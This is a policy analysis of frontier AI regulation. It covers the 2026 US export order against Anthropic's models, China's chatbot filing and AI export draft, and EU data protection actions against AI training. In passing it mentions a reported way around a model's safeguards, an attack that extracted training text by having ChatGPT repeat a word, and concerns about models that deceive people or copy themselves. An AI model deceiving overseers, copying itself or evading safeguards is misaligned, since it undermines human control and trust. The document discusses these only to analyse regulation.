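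Lutnick partly relented on June 26. In a second letter, he let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a license to organizations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Anthropic described the approved organizations as American ones that run and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick wrote that his department had evaluated "diversion risks" and that appropriate safeguards were in place, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He did not mention Fable 5, so for four days some customers could use Mythos 5 but nobody could use Fable 5, even though it had more safeguards. That makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the models, since it had approved the Mythos users by name and knew nothing about most of Fable's.

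Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic had by then added a safeguard that it says blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of refusing more harmless requests. It also made four commitments:

- to give government evaluators early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to the safeguards around them
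- to tell the government quickly about significant ways around its safeguards and about patterns of misuse
- to provide staff and computing power for joint security research
- to work toward a voluntary security and testing standard for the industry

Anthropic says some of this was already under way. Lutnick's second letter mentions only a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". It isn't clear which promises, if any, were a condition for lifting the order. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was also unclear what changes had satisfied Commerce, especially on access by foreign nationals.

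OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process without receiving an export order. On June 26, at the administration's request, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes them as government-approved. OpenAI called this a short-term step toward wider release. The request had no stated legal force, but OpenAI had good reason to cooperate because a competitor had just lost its two best models overnight.

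### Is using a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two provisions, and Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) confirms both. The first, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), is part of the 2018 export control act and authorizes interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS tell a company that it needs a license when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain countries' military intelligence services.

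Either provision can support the order only if export law covers models. Weights are the easiest case. Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself", and giving a foreign employee a copy would fit the ordinary meaning of a deemed export. But Lutnick restricted the models themselves, which Mayer Brown says Commerce had never done before. The 2018 act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was.

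Access is a bigger difficulty because, under the EAR, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Someone who asks Fable 5 to summarize a contract sees the summary but not the model's weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. In a 2016 rule, BIS wrote that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release.

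BIS's opinions on cloud services from 2009, 2011 and 2014 also supported the opposite view, since they exempt remote use that transfers no technology or source code. All three were still on the agency's website when Lutnick sent his letter. The House voted for the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked power over remote access.

The order's geographic reach is also hard to justify. The military-intelligence provision applies to listed countries such as China, Russia and Venezuela, but Lutnick's order applied equally to a Canadian lawyer and a Russian intelligence officer. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement based on that worry. Commerce could reply that nationality checks are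 easy to evade, for example by a Russian officer posing as a Canadian lawyer. That would justify asking Anthropic to verify its users more carefully, but it is a weaker reason to require a license for every foreigner, including employees whose identities the company already knew.

Anthropic might also have invoked the exemption for published software, since Fable 5 was available to the public. The Harvard essay considers this plausible, but it is hard to reconcile with the company's better argument, that users received no software.

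### The case for the government's reading

The government has two better arguments than those in the letter. One concerns distillation, in which a developer asks someone else's model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. If enough access lets a Chinese laboratory reproduce much of what a model can do, using the model becomes harder to distinguish from obtaining it. Anthropic cannot easily dismiss this risk because it has often accused Chinese laboratories of distillation.

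The Harvard essay responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a computer translates into object code that it can run. The EAR's deemed-export rule covers source code but not object code, even though skilled engineers can sometimes work backward from object code to the source. If the possibility of slow, imperfect reconstruction doesn't make object code a deemed export, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model's answers one. The comparison is good, although a well-funded laboratory may recover far more through distillation, and far faster, than the people who wrote the rule had in mind.

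The other argument concerns the model's answers rather than the model itself. If a model gives a foreign user the information needed to build a controlled weapon, that answer can count as controlled technology. Another Just Security article, on AI outputs, argues that the definition of technology applies whether a person or an AI wrote the information. It also cites tests in which the Law Reform Institute and a specialist in arms export rules examined whether public frontier models could produce controlled information. The dispute over "release" does not arise under this theory, because the user plainly receives the answer.

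It would support an order to block certain kinds of answers, but Lutnick's order blocked all answers. To justify the broader order, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from the rest. Rozenshtein identifies this as the factual question the two sides disagreed on.

Commerce had no easy substitute in other laws. The Treasury's sanctions powers can apply to services as well as goods, and its Russia sanctions already cover some cloud services. But the emergency powers act that authorizes them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. An executive order on foreign technology in American networks covers imports rather than exports.

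No court appears to have ruled on any of this. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked a judge to vacate the order, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform around Fable 5. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports Legion's claim that the government exceeded its powers under the 2018 act and other laws.

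Commerce lifted the order a week later, which left little for a judge to vacate. Courts sometimes hear disputes over orders that ended too soon for review, but the plaintiff usually has to show that it may well face the same problem again. Export decisions are exempt from most ordinary court review, but a future plaintiff could still argue that Commerce exceeded the statute or violated the Constitution.

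BIS has since shown some caution about the June theory. Its November rule on rented computing power left the old opinions in place, and the agency could have written a much simpler rule if using something over a network were already an export.

### A power without a standard

Three days after the order, Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked in the Justice Department's national security division, said he thought the legal authority was at least plausible and called the letter "standardless". Later evidence supports his criticism of the letter better than his view of the legal authority.

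Commerce's authority to control exports is solid for model weights and arguable for specific dangerous answers. It is doubtful for ordinary use of a hosted model, which is what the order mostly stopped. The doubt mattered very little in practice, because a company that receives such a letter faces criminal penalties if it misreads the law and needs the government's goodwill for its next model. Commerce could therefore keep two frontier models off the market for weeks without ever having to defend its legal theory in court.

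The military-intelligence provision sets a test of "unacceptable risk", but Lutnick gave no measure of that risk in his first letter. In his second, he found Anthropic's safeguards "appropriate" without explaining how good safeguards have to be. Anthropic says government testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of Commerce, judged both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If that is right, another developer would struggle to work out from this case what would get its own model blocked.

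Such a letter can reasonably leave some things out, because a detailed explanation might help attackers, and officials who have just learned of a serious flaw can't spend months writing a rule. These reasons justify omitting details from a short emergency order, but they don't explain why Commerce published no criteria once the emergency was over. The administration later drew up a framework for frontier models, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that it was still not public in October and that outsiders did not know which models it covered.

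R Street also complains of selective enforcement, since the government had no reported plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The think tank argues that export controls work only where there are physical points of control, such as chips with serial numbers, and that an online service has none. Users can indeed hide their location or pass answers to a friend abroad. But the developer's servers were a point of control, which is why the June order took effect within hours. It was much harder for Anthropic to block only the people the order targeted than to block everyone.

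Commerce could write a better standard within existing law. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list for items that BIS has not yet classified elsewhere. BIS could use that category to publish the technical features that concern it, so every developer would know which models were covered. Entry 4E091 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, but compute alone is a poor indicator of whether a model's safeguards work.

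Working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, Anthropic has proposed a scale that deals with safeguards directly. It would score each newly found way around a model's protections on how much it adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes, and how easily people can find it. Because companies would be helping to write a test they have to pass, the government has good reason to examine their scores before adopting them. Still, with such a scale, both sides in June would have had to say how serious they thought the flaw was, and why.

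### Weights that anyone can download

The June order worked because Anthropic alone controlled access to the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer cut off access, and users can remove the safeguards from their own copies. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the worldwide spread of published weights "cannot be practically contained". Publication also takes the weights outside the EAR, so export controls stop applying at the same point that they become impractical to enforce.

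*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work "at the right chokepoints". Under present law, the clearest chokepoints are unpublished weights and chips. Unpublished weights can still be controlled technology, so BIS could restrict a private transfer to a foreign laboratory. BIS can also still restrict exports of chips, which a large open model needs in large numbers to serve many users.

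BIS could also try to restrict publication by narrowing the exemption for published technology. It did something similar for years when it required developers who posted encryption source code online to notify the government, but a license requirement would be a much heavier burden. A third Just Security article argues that controls on open models would destroy open access by requiring developers to identify their users, and would do little about misuse inside the United States. That objection is persuasive for ordinary models but less so for a model that could give many people the means to carry out a major attack, because publishing it could not be undone.

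US export controls would not stop foreign developers from publishing models. By the end of June, Chinese companies were releasing open models that rivaled Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* reports that in August some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organizations warned against broad restrictions, according to Lawfare.

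Export law is poorly suited to limiting American companies' use of Chinese AI models, because those models are coming into the United States. At most, it could stop Americans from sending the models, or versions they had modified, back out of the country. Limiting their use would require sanctions or rules on foreign technology, and neither would remove the copies already on people's computers.

### Whether weights are speech

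Restrictions on publishing weights would also raise a problem under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

Weights are different in at least one respect, since people can't read them. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions for a machine. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article in Lawfare, by contrast, argues that large language models have a clear claim to be "pure speech" because developers build them out of human expression. On that view, courts would apply strict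 scrutiny, which requires the government to show a compelling reason for a restriction and to draw it narrowly.

Rozenshtein's argument about what weights do when a computer runs them is the more persuasive one, but it doesn't settle every case. A researcher who publishes weights so that others can check a scientific result is communicating something, even if nobody can read the file unaided. A court might therefore uphold limits on a dangerous model but strike down a rule that covered all large models.

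In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks that the question is open, but that any licensing system for weights should include First Amendment protections either way. The Supreme Court set out such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The censor had to decide quickly and, to keep a film off the screen, had to go to court and prove that the law did not protect it. In later cases the court also required clear criteria, so that officials could not refuse permission because they disliked the applicant. Lutnick's order set no deadline for license decisions and left any court challenge to Anthropic or its customers.

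## China: approval before launch and control of exports

China has no general AI statute, but a company there cannot open a chatbot to the public until regulators have accepted it. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, built this system from laws on cybersecurity, data and privacy. Trade law controls technology that leaves the country, and in October 2026 the Ministry of Commerce proposed extending those controls to 23 AI technologies.

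### The parent laws and the AI measures

The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires companies that run networks to secure them and stop illegal content on them. The Data Security Law of 2021 ranks data by its importance to the state, with "core data" at the top and "important data" below it. The Personal Information Protection Law, also from 2021, is China's counterpart to the GDPR but is looser on one point that matters for AI training. According to the CADE Project's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, companies do not need explicit consent to use personal information that is already public, unless the person objects or the use unduly infringes their rights.

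The CAC and other agencies have used these laws to issue four main sets of AI-specific rules, and a single chatbot can fall under all four.

| Measure | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provisions on recommendation algorithms | March 2022 | Register influential algorithms and let users turn off personalization |
| Provisions on deep synthesis | January 2023 | Label synthetic or altered media and verify users' identities |
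| Interim Measures for generative AI | August 2023 | Assess and file public services, and control training data and output |
| Measures on labeling AI-generated content | September 2025 | Put visible labels on output and hidden ones in the file |

Since January 1, 2026, the Cybersecurity Law has also mentioned AI by name. An amendment added an article under which the state supports AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, improves ethical norms, and strengthens risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives developers no specific duty, but the CAC can cite it as authority for later AI measures instead of relying on general clauses about network security. The amendment also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of the law to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

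The State Council, China's cabinet, put a general AI law on its legislative plan in 2023, and Deng, in *Shape of China’s AI regulations and prospects*, expected DeepSeek's success to speed it up. But the CADE Project reports that China halted the effort and chose to regulate piece by piece. Later events fit this account better. China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* attributes this year's heavier enforcement to the labeling requirements and to new rules for particular sectors. The CAC has also kept writing rules for single products, such as its December 2025 proposal on chatbots that imitate human personalities and form emotional bonds with users.

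### Taking a chatbot to launch

The Interim Measures require a security assessment and a filing for services that can influence public opinion or mobilize society. This criterion comes from a 2018 rule on online forums, blogs and chat groups, but Deng explains that it also covers services that generate text, pictures, voice or video. In practice, a company that has trained its own language model has to file for almost any open-ended chatbot it offers to the public. If it builds the chatbot on another firm's filed model, it can use a lighter registration with the CAC's provincial office instead.

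The company makes two filings, one with the details of its algorithm and one for the service itself. The second goes to the provincial office and then to Beijing. It includes the safety assessment, the instructions for the people who labeled the training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. The filing works as an approval rather than a notification. Deng says that a service that fails the assessment cannot launch, and that one already on the market must be corrected or removed.

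A technical standard sets out how to do the assessment. China's cybersecurity standards committee issued the first version, the *Basic Security Requirements*, in 2024, and a full national standard on the same subject took effect in November 2025. The 2024 version lists 31 risks. Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine concern discrimination. The others cover commercial wrongdoing, violations of individual rights, and unreliable answers in specialized services such as medical advice.

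The company starts with its training data. It has to sample each source and reject any in which more than 5 percent of the material is illegal or "unhealthy". It then checks the assembled dataset by hand. According to the CADE Project, inspectors must draw at least 4,000 items at random, and at least 96 percent must be clean, so a dataset can pass with 160 bad items in a sample of 4,000. A sample of that size measures the overall share of bad material to within about one percentage point, but it is unlikely to catch rare material. If one document in 100,000 contained instructions for making a nerve agent, the inspectors would probably see none of them.

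To test the model's answers, the company then writes at least 2,000 questions that cover all 31 risks and asks the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, drawn from the categories of socialist values and discrimination. The model must refuse at least 95 percent when tested on a sample of 300.

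Another bank of at least 500 questions tests whether the model refuses too often. The questions cover subjects such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of a sample of 300. Without this limit, the easiest way to comply would be to refuse every question about politics. Instead, a chatbot must be able to discuss Chinese politics in terms that officials accept.

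Because the company charges for its app, it also needs a value-added telecommunications license. Telecom law requires this license for commercial internet services generally, so the company still needs one after the CAC accepts its model.

Once the chatbot is running, the company must label its output. Text must carry a visible notice, and images, audio and video must carry a mark or signal that people can see or hear. Files must also contain a hidden label in their metadata that identifies the provider and the item. Social media platforms must look for the hidden label and tell their users when they find one. If a platform finds no label but detects other signs of AI generation, it must mark the post as suspected AI content. A user can ask for output without the visible label, but the company must first make the user responsible for labeling it and then keep a record for at least six months.

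Chinese agencies can set only small fines in their own rules, so officials enforcing the Interim Measures use the parent laws to impose heavier ones. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. Where the parent laws provide no penalty, officials can issue a warning, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service, which would probably hurt a young company more than most fines.

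Enforcement after launch was light at first. Deng wrote in 2025 that most AI-related administrative penalties had concerned business qualifications and consumer rights, and that none had concerned personal information, data security or network security. The CAC has since become more active. Mills (2026) reports in *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* that the agency sanctioned several apps for breaking the labeling rules, including Jianying, a video editor, and Jimeng AI, an image and video generator. Both are from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

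### What filing does to a model's answers

The CAC's public list contained 346 generative AI services at the end of March 2025 and more than 700 by the end of that year. Apps that run on another company's filed model are listed separately. The totals show that filing has not kept large numbers of companies out of the market, but they are weak evidence of how strict the review is, because the CAC publishes only the services it accepts.

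Accounts from people who have been through the review are better evidence. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that CAC officials had gone to the office of a Hangzhou AI company to test its model. An employee said the model failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked competitors what to change, adjusted the model partly by guesswork, and passed on the second attempt after a process that took months. One employee's account proves little about the average case, but it shows that officials tested a model themselves and that the developer changed it as a result.

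Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 political questions to Chinese and foreign models. The Chinese models refused more often, gave shorter answers and made more factual errors. In January 2025, Wired tested DeepSeek's R1 model in the company's app and on computers that DeepSeek did not control. The app withheld or deleted answers that the other copies gave, although those copies still leaned toward official positions on some subjects. Some of the censorship therefore comes from filters around the model, which anyone running the published weights can leave out, and some comes from the weights themselves.

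Neither comparison isolates the effect of filing. Chinese companies were already liable for illegal content before the Interim Measures existed, and models trained on Chinese web pages learn from text that censors have already edited. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare the same model before and after its review, and developers have no reason to publish the earlier version. The pass rates and the Hangzhou account make it likely that filing adds to the censorship, but nobody has measured how much.

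### Models that never need to file

The Interim Measures apply only to services for the public in mainland China. A university can train a model for research, a bank can build one for its own staff, and a developer can run a service only for customers abroad, all without filing. Publishing weights for download also does not appear to count as a service, but a company that uses them to run a public chatbot must file.

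Research faces some regulation. According to the CADE Project, 2023 rules on science and technology require institutions working on language models that could sway social attitudes to set up ethics committees. But these committees belong to the institutions doing the research, so they are a weaker check than a regulator that can stop a launch.

Foreign companies face a higher barrier. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini are officially unavailable in mainland China, and the Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese rules. According to the CADE Project, Chinese firms may work with foreign open models such as Meta's Llama as long as they do not use these models to offer generative AI to the public.

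The exemption for internal use matters most for frontier models. A laboratory could let its own researchers use its strongest model for a year, or have the model write code for the next one, without CAC review. California's SB 53, by contrast, covers internal use.

### The export list of October 2026

The Ministry of Commerce already keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by a Georgetown University research center, includes battery manufacturing methods that the ministry added in July 2025. Little of the catalogue concerned AI before this year. The law firm Akin Gump describes an earlier draft amendment that would have narrowed one entry on AI interfaces to cover only interfaces for Chinese and minority languages.

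In Announcement No. 48 of October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (2026) instead proposed adding 40 technologies to the list, 23 of them in AI. It made the proposal under the Foreign Trade Law and the regulations on technology imports and exports. The AI entries cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. The ministry took public comments until November 15 and appears not to have published a final list by early December.

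The thresholds are in an annex, which Rong (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, summarizes. A large model's core technology becomes restricted if the model meets any one of three tests:

- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or individual weights
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world

The compute threshold is the same as California's and the one in the abandoned US control on model weights. The ranking test is less predictable because an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones.

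Other entries depend on training data or use. Companies could not export a model trained on China's core data and would need a license for one trained on important data, so the Data Security Law's ranking of data would also determine how trade law treats a model. (Separate rules limit sending the data itself abroad.) The ban would also cover high-performance agents built mainly for defense, core government work or critical infrastructure, and AI that writes and mutates malicious software. AI that helps find security flaws would need a license.

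*商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by the state broadcaster CCTV News, gives the ministry's answers to reporters about which kinds of foreign business count as exports. The test is whether restricted technology moves from inside China to somewhere outside. Installing a restricted model on a customer's servers abroad counts as an export, but offering the model through an app, a website or a programming interface does not, nor does putting a lightweight version on a device. Washington's June order treated a foreigner's remote use of Anthropic's models as an export, whereas Beijing's draft leaves that kind of use outside technology export law.

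Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, would be restricted because, according to Rong, it has more than 2 trillion parameters and closed weights. If Baidu licensed the model to a Saudi telecom company to run on the company's own machines, Baidu would need an export license. If Baidu ran the model on its own cloud servers in Singapore, it could qualify for an automatic license, which the ministry says it will usually grant as soon as a company reports the export. If the Saudi company sent its questions to Baidu's servers in Beijing, Baidu would not need a license.

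The draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Rong lists Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max as models above the size threshold whose open versions it would not cover. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters but is in the global top ten, and the draft does not cover it because DeepSeek has published its weights.

The ministry counts open-sourcing among the exports that get automatic licenses, so officials would apparently know before a company published a restricted model for the first time, even if they almost never objected. US export law has no equivalent step. If Beijing later decided that some open models were too dangerous or too valuable to publish, it could stop granting those licenses automatically.

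One duty has applied since October 16. Companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or let a foreign party take control of its owner. This includes deals already under way on that date, and companies must judge for themselves whether their technology is on the list. They must tell the ministry the recipient, destination, intended use and expected value. The ministry presents registration as a record, not a permit, but it gives officials time to intervene before a deal closes.

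The requirement to register changes of control looks like a response to the case of Manus, an AI agent developed in China. Rong recounts that the company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December, Meta announced that it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion, and Chinese authorities began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the purchase under the rules for reviewing foreign investment, and in August Manus said the deal was over. By then its core staff had been abroad for a year. A registration requirement would have alerted the ministry earlier, at least if the company's technology was on the list.

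The exemption for apps and programming interfaces may not be permanent. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a Reuters report from July that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft does not limit such access, and Chinese developers earn money abroad largely by selling it cheaply.

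### Fast rules and narrow tests

Supporters of the Chinese approach point to its speed. The CAC published its draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT appeared, and the final version took effect that August. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began two years later. The CAC also softened its requirements between the two versions. The draft would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate, while the final rules require them to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. Because the CAC writes rules for one product at a time, it can correct a mistake without reopening a large statute.

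If a Chinese company wanted to launch a public chatbot with dangerous hacking skills, the CAC could also refuse the filing under its existing rules. Washington had to improvise this power in June. Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) describes China's version as "already built".

The system's tests may not reveal such skills. Critics regard the system as censorship with little attention to catastrophic risk, and the 2024 standard largely supports their view. Its 31 risks include no separate category for help with biological weapons or for a model that escapes human control. According to the introduction, developers should watch for models that deceive people or copy themselves, and for help with malware and with biological or chemical weapons, but there is no test or pass rate for any of these. A developer therefore has to prove that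 its chatbot avoids subversive answers in at least 90 percent of cases, but can file without showing how much the model would help someone attack a power station.

Chinese officials have recently given more attention to wider risks, though mostly outside binding law. Mills reports that the third version of the country's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in September 2026, extends to agents and open-source models. The earlier versions were guidance. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that in July the authorities began building a benchmark for large models, covering concerns such as data leaks and false answers. In September, according to AsiaOne, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting advanced AI incidents to each other.

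The export draft addresses dangerous capabilities more directly than the filing rules do, because it names software that writes its own malicious code. But it would stop a company from sending that technology abroad, not from developing it in China.

The critics are right about what the filing process tests now, but its supporters argue more convincingly that it could easily test for more. The CAC could require questions about weapons and cyberattacks by revising a technical standard, without a new law. The process would still miss models that a laboratory keeps for its own use, unless the government also extended the Interim Measures beyond services offered to the public.

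## Data protection orders against AI training and chatbots

The EU's GDPR applies to a chatbot's answers about people and to the court reports, forum posts and school staff lists its developer copied for training. Data protection authorities, which also police mailing lists and security cameras, can therefore give orders to the companies that build frontier models.

### What a developer owes and what a regulator can do

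A developer needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6 of the GDPR to process personal data. Developers cannot get consent, one of these grounds, from everyone who appears on a web page, so most rely on "legitimate interest", which allows processing without consent as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. Article 9 bans the use of information about health, religion, politics or sex life unless a narrow exception applies.

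The developer must also tell people what it does with their data, although it can skip individual notices if they would take disproportionate effort. People can demand that it correct false information, ask it to erase their data and object to its use.

A data protection authority can fine a company, order it to erase data, or ban it from processing data. The maximum fine is 4 percent of worldwide turnover or 20 million euros, whichever is higher. A ban is the most drastic of these measures for a chatbot, because it cannot answer users without processing what they type.

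A company's location determines which authority may act against it. Under the one-stop shop system, a company with a main office in the EU deals mainly with the regulator of the country where that office is located. For many large technology companies, this "lead authority" is Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC). Another country's regulator can step in in urgent cases, but its measures last at most three months and apply only in its own country. If a company has no EU office, any national authority can proceed against it.

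### Opinion 28/2024

In September 2024 the DPC asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together, how these rules apply to AI models. The authorities had no common position. The EDPB issued its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) that December.

The board first considered whether a finished model contains personal data. Developers would prefer a finding that it doesn't, because the GDPR would then not apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection authority had taken roughly that view in July 2024, reasoning that a language model stores word fragments and the statistical links between them, not records about people.

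The board decided that regulators must judge each model separately, because personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are insignificant for every person in the training data: that somebody could extract the person's data directly from the model, and that somebody could obtain it through queries, deliberately or by accident. Regulators must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else, including people not meant to have access, is reasonably likely to use. The developer must support its claim of anonymity with evidence, such as the results of simulated attacks.

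A frontier chatbot would have trouble passing the board's test. The board's footnotes cite Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), who told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever until it began to print its training text. They spent about $200 and recovered more than 10,000 passages, some containing real people's contact details. Developers can block that kind of attack, but on a literal reading of the test, a model also fails if it can say where a living politician was born, because that answer relates to someone in the training data.

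For the legitimate interest test, suppose a company wants to train a chatbot on public social media posts. It has to pass three steps:

1. **Interest.** The aim must be lawful, clearly stated and real. The board lists developing a conversational agent as an example, so this step is easy.
2. **Necessity.** Training on the posts must serve the aim, and no less intrusive method may be reasonably available that works just as well. If the company could build the chatbot without personal data, it fails here.
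3. **Balance.** People's interests and rights must not override the company's. Regulators look at how sensitive the posts are, how many people they concern, and whether those people could reasonably expect this use. A line in a privacy policy does not settle what people expect.

A company that would otherwise fail the third step can add safeguards beyond those the law already requires. It might delay training for a while after collecting the posts, offer an unconditional opt-out, replace names with invented ones, or exclude websites that disallow automated scraping. The board did not say how much weight each safeguard should carry, so two regulators could apply the same test to the same company and reach different conclusions.

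The board also said that when training was unlawful, a regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If partial erasure is impossible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the measure is proportionate.

If a model trained unlawfully on personal data still contains such data, its developer's later use of it may also be unlawful, and regulators have to examine the circumstances. Another company that deploys the model is expected to check where it came from and, for example, whether a court or regulator has ruled against the developer. If the developer has made the model anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to running it, and the earlier breach does not affect that use. A developer that broke the law in training could therefore pay a fine and keep the model if it could prove that the model was anonymous.

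### Italy's case against ChatGPT

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. Ten days after a data leak at ChatGPT on March 20, 2023, it imposed an urgent ban on processing the data of people in Italy, according to the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026). OpenAI shut off ChatGPT in the country. On April 11 the Garante suspended the ban and set conditions, including a campaign in the Italian media. The service returned at the end of April with clearer privacy notices, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

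The Garante could move this fast partly because OpenAI had no recognized EU base. OpenAI had set up an Irish subsidiary only six days before the ban, and the DPC did not recognize it as the company's EU establishment until February 15, 2024.

In a decision dated November 2, 2024, the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros and ordered a six-month public information campaign. It found that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis before training began, had not reported the leak to the Garante, and had not checked users' ages. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations* also reports that the Garante found OpenAI had not given users enough information. The Garante did not order OpenAI to delete or retrain a model.

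The Rome court annulled the whole decision on jurisdictional grounds on March 18, 2026. The judge held that the Italian case should have moved to Ireland once the DPC recognized OpenAI's office there. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that recognition. The judge found no legal basis for separating completed violations from continuing ones, and noted that other national authorities had handed their OpenAI files to the DPC.

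The court did not need to rule on OpenAI's nine other objections, so it never decided whether the company had a legal basis for training ChatGPT. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) sums up the European enforcement record as "One Fine, Zero Survivors". That omits Italy's 5 million euro fine in 2025 against Luka, the company behind the companion chatbot Replika, but the record is still poor.

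The trade publication PPC Land blames the one-stop shop, which it says encourages companies to choose one country to set up in. The Italian case supports the complaint, since the court agreed that the investigation had begun lawfully, but it was undone because OpenAI opened an office in Dublin. But a model has one set of weights for all of Europe, and without the one-stop shop, 27 regulators could give its developer orders that no single training run could satisfy. The more serious problem is that Ireland had published no decision on ChatGPT's training when the Italian one was overturned.

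### Public posts as training data

The DPC has been quicker to act against companies that train on their own users' posts. In July 2024 the social network X changed its settings so that Europeans had to opt out to keep their public posts from being used to train the chatbot Grok (Euronews, 2024). On August 8 the DPC made an urgent application to the Irish High Court, a step it says no lead authority had taken before. X agreed to suspend its use of posts processed between May 7 and August 1, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024).

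The Data Protection Commission (DPC, 2024) announced that X made that promise permanent on September 4 and that the court struck out the case. X had agreed not to train on about 12 weeks of European posts, and it kept Grok on the market. The DPC opened a formal inquiry into Grok's training in April 2025 and appears not to have announced a decision.

A newer dispute concerns AI agents, which can collect information about people other than their users. In November 2026 the DPC asked X to stop training models on such information gathered by its agent, Grok Bot. X confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to a POLITICO report cited in EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*. Legitimate interest is harder to argue for this information than for public posts, because someone who writes to a friend has little reason to expect that the friend's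 software will pass the message on for training.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) handles AI mostly through talks with companies rather than orders. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026), dated December 4, describes recent discussions with several global technology companies about agents and related model training. In September, the DPC had published a review of its AI supervision from 2021 to 2025. According to Woollacott (2026), in *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*, the regulator claims to have secured significant improvements in compliance. Unlike fines, talks can change a product before launch, but outsiders mostly have to rely on the regulator's own account of the results.

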